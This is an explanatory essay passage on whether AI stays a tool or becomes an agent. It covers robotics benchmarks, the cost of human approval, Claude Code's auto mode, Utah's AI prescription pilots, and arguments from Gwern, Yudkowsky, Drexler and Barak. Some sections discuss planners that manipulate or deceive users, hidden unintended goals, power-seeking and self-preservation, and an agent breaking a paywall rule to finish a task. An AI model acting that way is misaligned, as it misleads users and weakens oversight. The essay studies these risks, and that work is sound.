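Even so, AlphaFold has become broader. Its third version, from 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and it predicted how small molecules attach to proteins more accurately than standard tools built for that purpose. Weather models have broadened too. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, was trained on about forty years of reconstructed global weather. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures in its test. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, was trained on a wider mixture of weather and climate data, and its developers then adapted it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. In both fields, breadth helped when the additional tasks involved much the same physics, but none of these systems can write an essay or a computer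 program.

Chess shows that a general learning method can produce specialised players. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) used a single algorithm for chess, shogi and go, but trained a separate network for each game. Today's chess engines also need very little computing power. Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer, so a general model would gain very little by learning to replace it. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest human player. If so, a general coding agent could probably write such a program, and it can certainly install an existing one.

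### Robot control

Robotics offers the best direct comparison, because general and specialised systems are now tested on the same tasks. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how the two kinds developed. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model only for planning, such as listing the steps for cleaning up a spill, while separate software moved the robot. The next year, Google further trained a language model that could interpret images on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so it could output positions for the robot's gripper. Many of the specialised systems that followed, known as vision-language-action models, are therefore general models that developers have narrowed to robotics.

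Before GPT-6 Astra appeared, Anthropic found that unmodified general models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, although they could complete real tasks by supervising an already trained controller.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated robot tasks with 50 attempts at each. Astra chose every movement, and ordinary software converted its choices into motor commands. Astra ranked first, ahead of 40 specialised systems. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had succeeded in under 1% of attempts with the same setup. The table gives success rates for Astra and the next two specialised systems.

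| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra (general) | DM0.5 (specialised) | G0.5 (specialised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Astra's overall lead was narrow, but it did far better than the specialised systems on some tasks and far worse on others. When the robot had to solve an equation with objects on a table, Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts and no specialised system ever succeeded. When the robot had to build a tower, the best specialised system succeeded in 79% of attempts and Astra in 2%. In one failed attempt, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. The comparison is slightly uneven because Zhang and colleagues gave the language models written descriptions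 of each task that the specialised systems did not have.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the test conditions. Before each test, Astra studied the demonstrations that developers normally use to train specialised systems, and wrote itself notes, reference movements and small programs. It could then take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Its success rate on RoboDojo reached 81.9%, largely because it noticed failed actions and tried again. The extra steps alone roughly tripled its success rate. Real robots have fewer chances to retry, because they can break things and their surroundings keep changing while the model thinks. The paper found that Astra could not easily raise its success rate on real robots by taking more time.

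The general models have improved quickly since. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports tests by the company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. Astra's average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. GPT-6.2 Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts. In Playground's index, general language models took the top two places in November. Precision had been their main weakness, but the leading system's odds of beating a fixed rival on it rose 21-fold in three months.

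Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows some of what language models still cannot do. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The test included no specialised systems, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

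A test on another simulator, RoboColiseum, compared four general models with specialised systems. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the general models were far better at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialised system called Paimon at physical jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

Specialised systems also keep a large advantage in speed and cost. Playground found that the best general model completed one in ten especially hard tasks with real robots, at about 30 minutes and $115 per success. If progress continued for a year at the pace seen since September, the best general model would complete about nine in ten, at three minutes and $12 per success. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete only about a quarter after that year.

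Breadth may not explain the recent gains. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, which on Playground's scale makes its odds of beating a given rival about nine times as high. Playground suspects that developers have begun to train their general models specifically for robots. If so, general models are overtaking specialised ones partly because they now receive the same kind of training.

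### Adaptability instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up artificial general intelligence as its goal. They argue that people are not general either, because they are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and bad at most others. Even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure such a system by how fast it learns something new, since no list of skills could be complete.

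In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected that the claim about people confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with him. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

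Both sides can be right, because they use "general" in different senses. A system that could quickly learn almost any useful task would still be general, so the paper supports Drexler's case for separate services less than its title suggests.

Other responses were mixed. Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* welcomed the proposal as a change of direction the industry badly needs. A blog post, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: Immediate Thoughts* (2026), accepted that human intelligence is specific but disagreed with the paper about specialisation. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which was not a reply to the paper, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, so they think a single scale from narrow to general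 describes it poorly. Astra's results on RoboDojo fit that expectation well.

The paper's main prediction is that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry", because a system that does both will probably do each worse than a specialist. A broad system might still match the specialists if it develops specialised parts internally, as the translation network in Drexler's example did. This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because if a general model did beat AlphaFold, the paper's supporters could say that it had specialised internally. For a customer, or for anyone worried about what the model might do, it would still be one system with both abilities.

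The paper also argues that today's language models probably can't manage long tasks, because their errors accumulate. If a model makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps without one is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate, that is about 37% after 100 steps. But the formula treats every error as final, whereas Astra's gains from extra steps on RoboDojo came from detecting and correcting mistakes.

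### General agents that call specialised systems

Developers usually let a general agent use a specialised system by giving the agent a description of the system, including its inputs and outputs. The agent writes a request, ordinary software runs the system, and the agent reads the result before deciding what to do next. An agent working on a new drug could send a protein's sequence to AlphaFold, check the prediction's confidence scores, and choose which molecules to test.

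Some of the best measurements of this hybrid come from robotics. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* paired Astra with π0.5, a specialised system that proposes movements quickly. Astra reviewed the proposals and could change them before the robot moved. The pair did substantially better than Astra alone. Frequent reviews were expensive, however, and reviewing longer sequences of movements at a time gave better value.

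The robotics company Galbot found that a similar arrangement reduced costs. In its *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of RoboDojo. Over 50 attempts they used 625 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), while Astra alone used 1.13 billion. At roughly one dollar per million tokens, that is about $12 an attempt instead of $23.

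*Robot-Use Agents*, a post on MIT's website, predicts that agents may soon use any internet-connected robot, much as they already use software. It cautions that proven robotic systems may be more reliable where safety is critical. That is a good reason to leave fast or delicate movements to a specialised controller, even if a general model decides where the robot goes.

Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend combining specialists into larger systems with carefully engineered coordination. In these experiments a general model does the coordinating, which is close to what Ngo predicted for Drexler's services. The general model also makes its own specialised tools, such as the small programs Astra wrote before its robot tests.

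This makes it hard to treat specialised and general AI as separate paths. A better protein model or robot controller lets both people and general agents do more. A company that builds only specialised systems may still supply parts for someone else's agent, whether or not people set that agent's goals.

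## Do speed and profit push people from tools to agents?

Karnofsky proposed tools that report an answer and then wait, so that a person decides whether to act on it. In 2016 the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such arrangements would not last. His economic reason is that agents are faster and cheaper because nobody has to approve their actions. His technical reason is that agents also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose actions can choose what to learn from and how long to think. The "want" in the title refers to pressure on the people who build and buy AI, so neither reason requires a tool to have wishes.

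### What approval costs

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering behind the earlier estimate of how far slow human work holds back AI research. If a share *p* of a job's original time goes to work that now runs *s* times faster, then for the whole job:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a person's approvals take 10% of the time on a job and AI can do the rest, so *p* is 0.9. Even infinitely fast AI doesn't shorten the approvals, so the job goes at most ten times faster. If the person reviews only one step in ten, approvals take 1% of the original time and the limit rises to a hundredfold. The table shows the speedups when AI is not infinitely fast.

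| Speed of the AI's part | Speedup, every step reviewed | Share of remaining time spent on approval | Speedup, one step in ten reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster than before | 1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 53% | 10 |
| 100 times faster | 9.2 | 92% | 53 |
| Infinitely fast | 10 | 100% | 100 |

Dropping nine in ten human reviews saves little time when the AI is slow, but makes the whole job almost six times quicker when the AI is a hundred times faster. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves, and Gwern thought it could justify a replacement that was worse than the person in many other ways.

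Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half of the delay, better software cannot make the system more than twice as fast. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern was not very surprised, because a high-frequency trading firm could not be profitable with many people in the loop.

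He also argued that people usually want a result, and that advice is a substitute for it. A driver who asks for a route would rather be at the destination without having driven. He wrote that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters might slow the move from tools to agents, or even stop it in places, but that the pressure to adopt agents would remain.

Amdahl's law assumes that the AI waits while the person decides. But someone who supervises ten agents can approve a step for one while the other nine work. The person's attention still limits how much gets done, but the agents spend much less time waiting. People can also approve a whole plan at once, which can replace a hundred decisions about its steps. The law also measures only time, so a review that prevents an expensive mistake counts only as a delay.

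### How choosing improves learning

Gwern considered his technical argument the more important one. Its clearest support comes from active learning, in which a system picks the examples it learns from.

Suppose a material fails above some temperature, and a system has to find that temperature to within one part in a thousand of the possible range. Testing at random temperatures would take roughly a thousand tests. If the system chooses each test, it can always try the middle of the remaining range and discard half, so ten tests are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024. In general, for a precision of ε, choosing the tests reduces the number needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Few real problems are this simple, but choosing data carefully often helps.

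Games and robots provide other examples. DeepMind first trained its Go program AlphaGo to predict the moves of human players, which brought it to professional strength. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game in its data contained. A robot arm that moves at random almost never grips anything, so a record of its movements contains hardly any successes to learn from. The arm can improve if it instead tries its best movement so far and then varies it.

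Gwern applied the same idea to what happens inside the computer, where he found "actions all the way down". The last column of the table, which is not from Gwern, shows that his examples differ greatly in how much they affect anything else.

| What the system chooses | Example | Effect outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Where to direct its computation | A translation network gives more weight to the relevant words | None |
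| How to design a network | A program searches through possible designs | Uses computing power |
| Which data to learn from | An image classifier asks for labels on the pictures it finds hardest | Small; people supply the labels |
| Which experiments to run | A program plays itself at Go, or a laboratory system tests a drug | From none to very large |
| What to do for a user | A program trades shares or sends messages | Direct |

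A translation network that sets how much weight to give each word is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it returns a translation and stops. Nobody wants to approve those weights, and leaving them to the network gives up no control over the world. Most of Gwern's technical evidence concerns internal choices like these. It is good evidence for letting AI direct its own computation, but weaker evidence for letting it act in the world without approval.

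Experiments in the real world fall in between. A tool can propose each experiment and wait for a person to approve it, though the waiting limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. But choosing experiments well also reduces the number of approvals needed. In the temperature example, a person who approved each of the ten chosen tests would still finish long before someone who ran a thousand random ones.

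### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also offered what he called a "trivial proof" that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing but report, as a tool does, so every option open to a tool is also open to an agent. The agent's best option is therefore at least as good as the tool's, and is better whenever acting helps.

He attached two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a horizon long enough for the benefits of exploration to outweigh the losses. If exploring takes *m* trials that each lose *c*, and the lesson gains *g* on each of *N* later occasions, exploration is worthwhile only when *N* × *g* is greater than *m* × *c*. A warehouse robot that destroys 1,000 one-dollar boxes while learning to save a cent per box breaks even after handling another 100,000. A government that will face a particular crisis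 only once has no later occasions on which to recover its losses.

The proof also requires that the agent and its user judge results in the same way, a condition Gwern did not list. If an agent's goal differs slightly from the user's, a larger set of options gives it more ways to produce something the user dislikes.

Another limitation is that the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers have fixed budgets. Gwern accepted that agents are harder to build and may take much more computing power to train, though he expected them to win in the long run. Until then, a company might get better answers from a tool for the same money. The proof also leaves out the tool's user. In practice, the alternative to an agent is a tool whose user acts on its advice, though more slowly than an agent would.

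### Fast decisions and slow ones

The pair's main disadvantage is speed, which matters most for decisions that have to be made quickly. Drexler expected people to give AI direct control of tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where responding late means losing. Strategic decisions are less urgent but have higher stakes, and there is often no agreed measure of success. He argued that a system able to make an excellent strategic decision could equally well suggest several excellent options, so people could get most of the benefit and still make the choice.

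His example was American nuclear strategy. Officials have revised it over decades, yet it provides for an immediate and overwhelming counterstrike. So a strategy chosen slowly can include very fast responses. Even in an emergency nobody had planned for, a leader could look over a list of good options and pick one on instinct.

Drexler also divided people's involvement in AI research into three roles. Participation means doing some of the work inside the research loop, guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for danger in order to intervene. In terms of Amdahl's law, only participation necessarily adds to the time that AI can't reduce, so people could leave the loop and still guide and monitor it.

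The division fits how people already use coding agents, but it works less well when small decisions add up. A trading program can build a ruinous position from thousands of trades that each look harmless, leaving the firm with a strategy nobody chose. Guiding an agent also takes people time. If research runs ten times faster, a monthly review has to cover what used to be ten months of progress, so people must either review more often or understand less of what they review.

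Drexler's forecast that senior decision-makers would keep their authority was also conditional. He thought the risks of giving it up would outweigh the benefits "absent high confidence" that AI would consistently make the choices people would prefer. A long run of good decisions by AI could produce that confidence, whether or not it was justified.

### Prediction and the "intelligence forklift"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, answered the technical argument differently. He agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he did not think a person must always be in the loop. But he claimed that most of the intelligence in an AI system would come from very large models trained to predict static data, because few other uses of computing power produce as much ability. He called such a model an "intelligence forklift". By his account, 99.9% of the computation for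 GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, went into training the predictor, and a light adapter then turned it into a useful chatbot.

The exact share is out of date because developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as code that passes its tests. This training is a large part of why coding agents work. Gwern was right that learning from the results of actions would matter more as tasks became harder. But the leading agents still start from a model trained to predict text, so Barak's description of their starting point has held up.

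His claim does little to weaken the economic argument and, if anything, suggests that agents will be cheap to make. On his figures for GPT-3.5, someone who already had the predictor could build the rest for about a thousandth of the total cost. A company that set out to sell only a tool would have little work left to turn it into an agent, and so would anyone who obtained a copy of its model.

### What an untrustworthy agent is worth

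In her 2022 essay, Grace also objected to the economic argument on the grounds that an agent people can't trust is worth less to them, however capable it is. Employers would not give a brilliant accountant access to the company's bank account if they suspected the accountant of theft. Competition should therefore favour agents that do what their users want, and may favour tools where no such agent exists.

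Requiring a person to approve each step slows an AI down, and it becomes less worthwhile as harmful steps become rarer. Approval is worth keeping while *q* × *r* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance that a step is harmful, *r* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *H* the cost of the harm, and *c* the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs 50 cents of someone's time, a harmful step costs $10,000, and the reviewer catches half of them. If one step in 1,000 is harmful, each review prevents an average of $5 in harm, well above its cost. If one step in 100,000 is harmful, each review prevents an average of only five cents in harm, so it costs more than it saves.

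A company therefore has a financial reason to remove the person where the agent is reliable and its mistakes cost the company little. This is a narrower claim than Gwern's. These conditions offer limited protection, though, because the company counts only the harm it will have to pay for, which may be much less than the harm to everyone else. It also has to estimate *q* from experience, and ordinary use may reveal little about rare failures or a goal that nobody intended the agent to have.

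The calculation also gives people no reason to want an agent with goals of its own. Speed and profit can explain a move from tools to agents, but to explain a move to self-directed agents, someone would have to show that customers gain when an agent has goals they did not choose, or that they can't tell when an agent has such goals.

### How much autonomy users grant

Software is the best place to check these arguments, because coding agents are widespread and their developers can measure how people use them. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns, or stretches of uninterrupted work, almost doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users had doubled.

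The rise was gradual, with no jump when new models appeared, which suggests that it came from users' growing trust as well as better models. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic still concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, so users were responding to the pressure Gwern described, but slowly.

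The agent initiated some of the remaining pauses. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, accounting for 35% of its stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. This resembles Drexler's menu of options, except that the system decides when to present it.

The default has since moved further towards autonomy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions for individual and team subscribers would use an automated check instead of asking the user to approve each step. A separate classifier examines each action and blocks risky ones, after which Claude usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. In October Anthropic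 extended the arrangement to most of its Claude apps.

Many users had already stopped reviewing every step. They approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was rising by roughly one percentage point a week.

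People paid more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Many single actions are routine, so the difference doesn't prove that people review plans well. But it does suggest that Drexler's division has some basis in behaviour, because users let Claude handle the tactical steps and still disputed its strategy.

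Among business customers, those who adopted the automatic mode completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). If the new mode caused the whole increase by removing approval time, Amdahl's law implies that approvals had been taking 20% of the time, since 1/(1 − 0.2) is 1.25. That is probably too high, because the customers who adopted it early may have been more productive anyway, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. Even a 25% gain is small compared with the tenfold and hundredfold limits in the table. Without the permission requests, people still had to decide what to build and check the finished code.

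Anthropic benefits when people use its product more, so its figures on the advantages deserve some caution. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes Claude makes to live systems. Coding is also an unusually favourable case for autonomy, because a developer can often undo a mistake. In the February study, software engineering made up nearly half of the actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible.

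### Prescriptions in Utah

Medicine is a harder test, because mistakes can injure people and the law normally requires a licensed prescriber. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements to let AI programs handle some prescriptions, and that the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene. Utah's first pilot covered only renewals. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to write new prescriptions for acne, starting at $4.99 a month.

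A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Physicians become less involved over three stages, which the table lists as the company described them in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The last column follows from the rules.

| Stage | Patients and minimum length | What physicians do | Reviews per prescription |
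|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 patients; four weeks | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 2 |
| 2 | Up to 500 patients; eight weeks | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 1 |
| 3 | After stage 2 | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | A little over 0.1 |

The delay ends at stage 2, when the AI begins to issue prescriptions directly, but the physicians' workload only halves. Most of the labour saving comes at stage 3. If a review takes three minutes, an hour of a physician's time covers ten prescriptions in stage 1, twenty in stage 2 and nearly 200 in stage 3. The company charges $4.99 a month, so it has an obvious interest in reaching stage 3.

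The system can't decide by itself to advance. It must first agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system must never miss a "hard stop", a rule that forces the system to block a case or pass it to a person. The system may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and it must exclude anyone who is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. In the terms of the earlier calculation, Utah has kept *H* small while it measures *q*.

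The measurement is still rough. If no serious event occurs among 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none occurs among 500, the upper limit is about 0.6%. Those limits may be good enough for an acne cream but would be alarming for a heart drug.

Doctronic's pilot for prescription renewals shows that loosening human oversight can be slow. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that patients pay $4 and choose from about 190 medicines. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its rules call for a clinician. Doctronic originally needed only 250 prescriptions in total to leave the first phase, but the state changed the terms so that each group must qualify separately. The Utah Office of AI Policy's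 *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that, about three months after the launch, a practitioner still had to authorise every request.

Doctronic's AI did not quickly take over most of the work, although the company says that it agrees with doctors 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events. It completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, reported in July that Utah's medical board wanted the project halted.

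The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to a person. That seems optimistic, because a renewal brings in $4 and a few minutes of a doctor's time could easily cost more than that. The company would then make more money on each case the AI handles alone.

Both companies' systems are specialised agents. In the later stages they act without prior approval, but they do only one kind of task and don't choose its purpose. The pressure towards agents has made them more autonomous without making them more general or giving them goals of their own.

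Utah can also reverse the process. After a severe adverse event in Nolla's pilot, the AI must stop prescribing independently and physicians must again review every case. The company could probably manage that with a few hundred patients. A large service that had hired only enough physicians for stage 3 would need almost ten times as many reviews, and it might have to turn patients away until it hired more.

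## Does a system built as a tool stay a tool?

A company could resist the commercial pressure to build agents and sell only advice, as Karnofsky proposed, but its product might still do more than the company intended. The advice could steer the person who reads it, a possibility Yudkowsky raised in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky. Training could also leave the system with aims that nobody gave it. Researchers had little way of testing either possibility in 2012, but developers can now search hundreds of millions of records for signs of unintended aims.

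### What a planner optimises

Karnofsky sketched a far more capable Google Maps that works out what the user wants, scores every possible action and reports the best one. Yudkowsky identified four parts that nobody had explained how to build: one to interpret the user's wishes, one to predict consequences, one to find good plans without trying every action, and one to explain the result.

The search is difficult because no real planner can score every action. A route-finding program may instead rate each partial route by *g* + *w* × *h*, where *g* is the distance so far, *h* is an estimate of the distance remaining, and *w* is a weight. If the weight is 1.5 and the estimate is never too high, the program may miss the shortest route, but its answer will be at most 50% longer. Open-ended problems have no such guarantee, so the plan depends partly on which options the search can generate easily.

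Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. They did it by inventing new algorithms and running them on a cluster of computers. A planner that could improve on such work would have to do original research and write its own code. So it would already have most of the abilities that make people worry about agents, even if it only reported its results.

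Explaining a plan to the user is also a problem. If a user asks Deep Blue why a pawn should move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by thought alone that the protein will fold as predicted. A user who can't follow the reasons has to take the plan on trust, so human approval adds little protection.

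This problem is less serious when an answer is easy to test. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates can learn it. Anyone can check a 20-move solution to a Rubik's cube by turning the cube, and a laboratory can test a protein design by making the protein. People will also want a planner's help with mergers and wars, where there is no such test of its advice.

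### The cheapest way to be rid of a disease

Developers could require every plan to be understandable, but then the system has to choose its words for their effect on the user's mind. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that there is none, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The answer fully meets the request as worded, because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

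The obvious repairs have faults of their own. The table sets out the measures Yudkowsky considered.

| What the system maximises | An answer that scores well | Why it scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the disease at the lowest cost | The hopeless forecast | The measure leaves out the patient's survival |
| Accuracy of what the user comes to believe | The same forecast | The forecast makes itself come true |
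| A good final result | A useful falsehood | The user acts on it and the result is good by the system's measure |
| The user's happiness | Persuasion to take drugs | The drugs raise the measured happiness |

Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, that a program needs an exact measure of a good suggestion, and that defining that measure reintroduces the danger. He didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, but he concluded that building a safe planner would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, although a planner that never modified itself would remove one part of the problem.

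Taken literally, the example is out of date, because a chat model of 2026 would almost certainly assume that the patient wants to live. Drexler had expected machine learning to provide this kind of understanding, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that nearly everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. But a system that understands people well is also better able to persuade them.

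### Advice without persuasion

Drexler's answer was to change what developers optimise. Suppose a plan is worth *V* to a client who follows it and nothing to one who doesn't, and a message *m* leads the client to follow it with probability *p*(*m*). A system optimised for results maximises *p*(*m*) × *V*, so it scores higher when its message makes the client more likely to agree. Drexler would have it maximise *V* alone, which is the plan's value assuming the client follows it.

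Suppose a system recommends a plan worth $10,000 to each client who adopts it. An honest description persuades half of clients, and one that hides a risk persuades 90%. If the system is scored on results, the honest description averages $5,000 per client and the misleading one $9,000. Drexler's measure ignores how many clients accept the plan, so both descriptions score $10,000, and the system gains nothing by either hiding or mentioning the risk. Developers would therefore have to train it separately to describe its plans accurately.

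Drexler's measure removes only one of the two faults in the patient's case. It rules out the hopeless forecast, which has no value as advice because it recommends no action and works entirely through its effect on the reader. But a system could still recommend a fatal remedy, because it would remove the disease cheaply if the patient took it. Drexler accepted that avoiding such options depends on how well the system generates and assesses them.

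He also doubted that the market would reward neutral advice. If developers compete for users, the most popular system may be the one with the most appealing advice, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. Competition would then put *p*(*m*) back into the calculation. Such a product could manipulate its users on a large scale without having any goal of its own, because it is the company that wants to sell more of it. Drexler expected this kind of deception, by people seeking profit and power, to be the main concern.

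### Bounded goals and power

A more familiar worry is that a system would seek power as a means to whatever goal it has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that systems with many different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, a pattern known as instrumental convergence. Even a narrow goal can lead a system to seek resources. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that a machine meant to play the best possible game of chess could use every resource within reach to build more chess-playing machinery.

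Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Drexler used this second argument to limit the first, reasoning that if a superintelligent system can have any goal, it can have a small, short-term one. Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given, so acquiring long-term resources would have wasted effort. Drexler thought that practically every useful task was similarly bounded, including monitoring and upgrading other services. He also expected the pursuit of efficiency to suppress off-task planning.

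He did expect a whole economy of AI services to move towards Bostrom's intermediate goals. He called these tendencies tropisms, the word for the way plants grow towards light. The last column of the table follows his account.

| Intermediate goal | Why a long-range agent would pursue it | How it arises among services |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | It can't reach a distant goal after someone switches it off | People keep useful software and scrap the rest |
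| Keeping the same goals | A later version with other goals wouldn't finish the job | Security services block tampering but allow upgrades |
| Greater intelligence | It could find better plans | Developers use AI to improve AI |
| Better technology | It could do more | Companies compete on hardware and software |
| More resources | It could attempt more | Services earn money, or sometimes steal it |

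Drexler compared these tendencies to those of an ecosystem or the global economy, which also grow and use up resources without having a will. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since an economy can do great damage unintentionally. But it distinguishes the behaviour of a whole industry from the goals of any system in it.

His argument about single systems goes a little too far. A bounded goal limits how much power is worth having, but some power may still be useful. Considering only the task, taking something without permission is worthwhile if Δ × *V* is greater than *C*, where Δ is the increase in the chance of success, *V* is the value of success and *C* is the effort and penalties involved in taking it. A translator gains nothing from extra resources, but for an agent that can't finish its work because the data are behind a paywall, Δ may be close to 1. If its training attached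 no penalty to breaking the rule, *C* is a few seconds of work. Bounded tasks can therefore lead to small-scale power-seeking that ends when the task ends.

### Can short tasks produce long-range goals?

All of this assumes that a system trained on bounded tasks ends up with bounded goals. Barak and Edelman defended that assumption. They count a system as having a goal if pursuit of the goal is the simplest explanation of its past actions, and they call a goal long-term if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world. Short-term systems in their sense include many that act, such as self-driving cars. Three of the essay's numbered claims concern training:

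- **Claim 4:** in reinforcement learning, the useful signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows.
- **Claim 5:** developers will therefore build powerful systems by training them on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word.
- **Claim 6:** a long-term goal will reliably emerge from such training only if it is correlated with the short-term objective or causally related to it.

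Claim 4 rests on the risk of dead ends, which accumulates over a long task as uncorrected errors do. If each step has a 5% chance of ruining the attempt, only about 0.6% of hundred-step attempts earn a reward. Chess and Go are unusually easy in this respect, because they have few legal moves and a program can return to an earlier position and try again.

The obstacle is smaller than it looked in 2022, because reinforcement learning now starts from models that already avoid most dead ends. If each step has a 0.1% chance of reaching a dead end, 37% of thousand-step attempts avoid them all. In security exercises that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, its models worked on a single task for roughly 10 to 34 hours, far short of the years that Barak and Edelman had in mind.

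To support claim 5, they compared training with learning on the job. A worker who takes in ten pages a day processes about two million tokens a year, so would need around 500,000 years to get through a trillion tokens of training data. (The essay gives five million, which seems to be a mistake.) They inferred that most of a system's abilities would be fixed before anyone put it to work.

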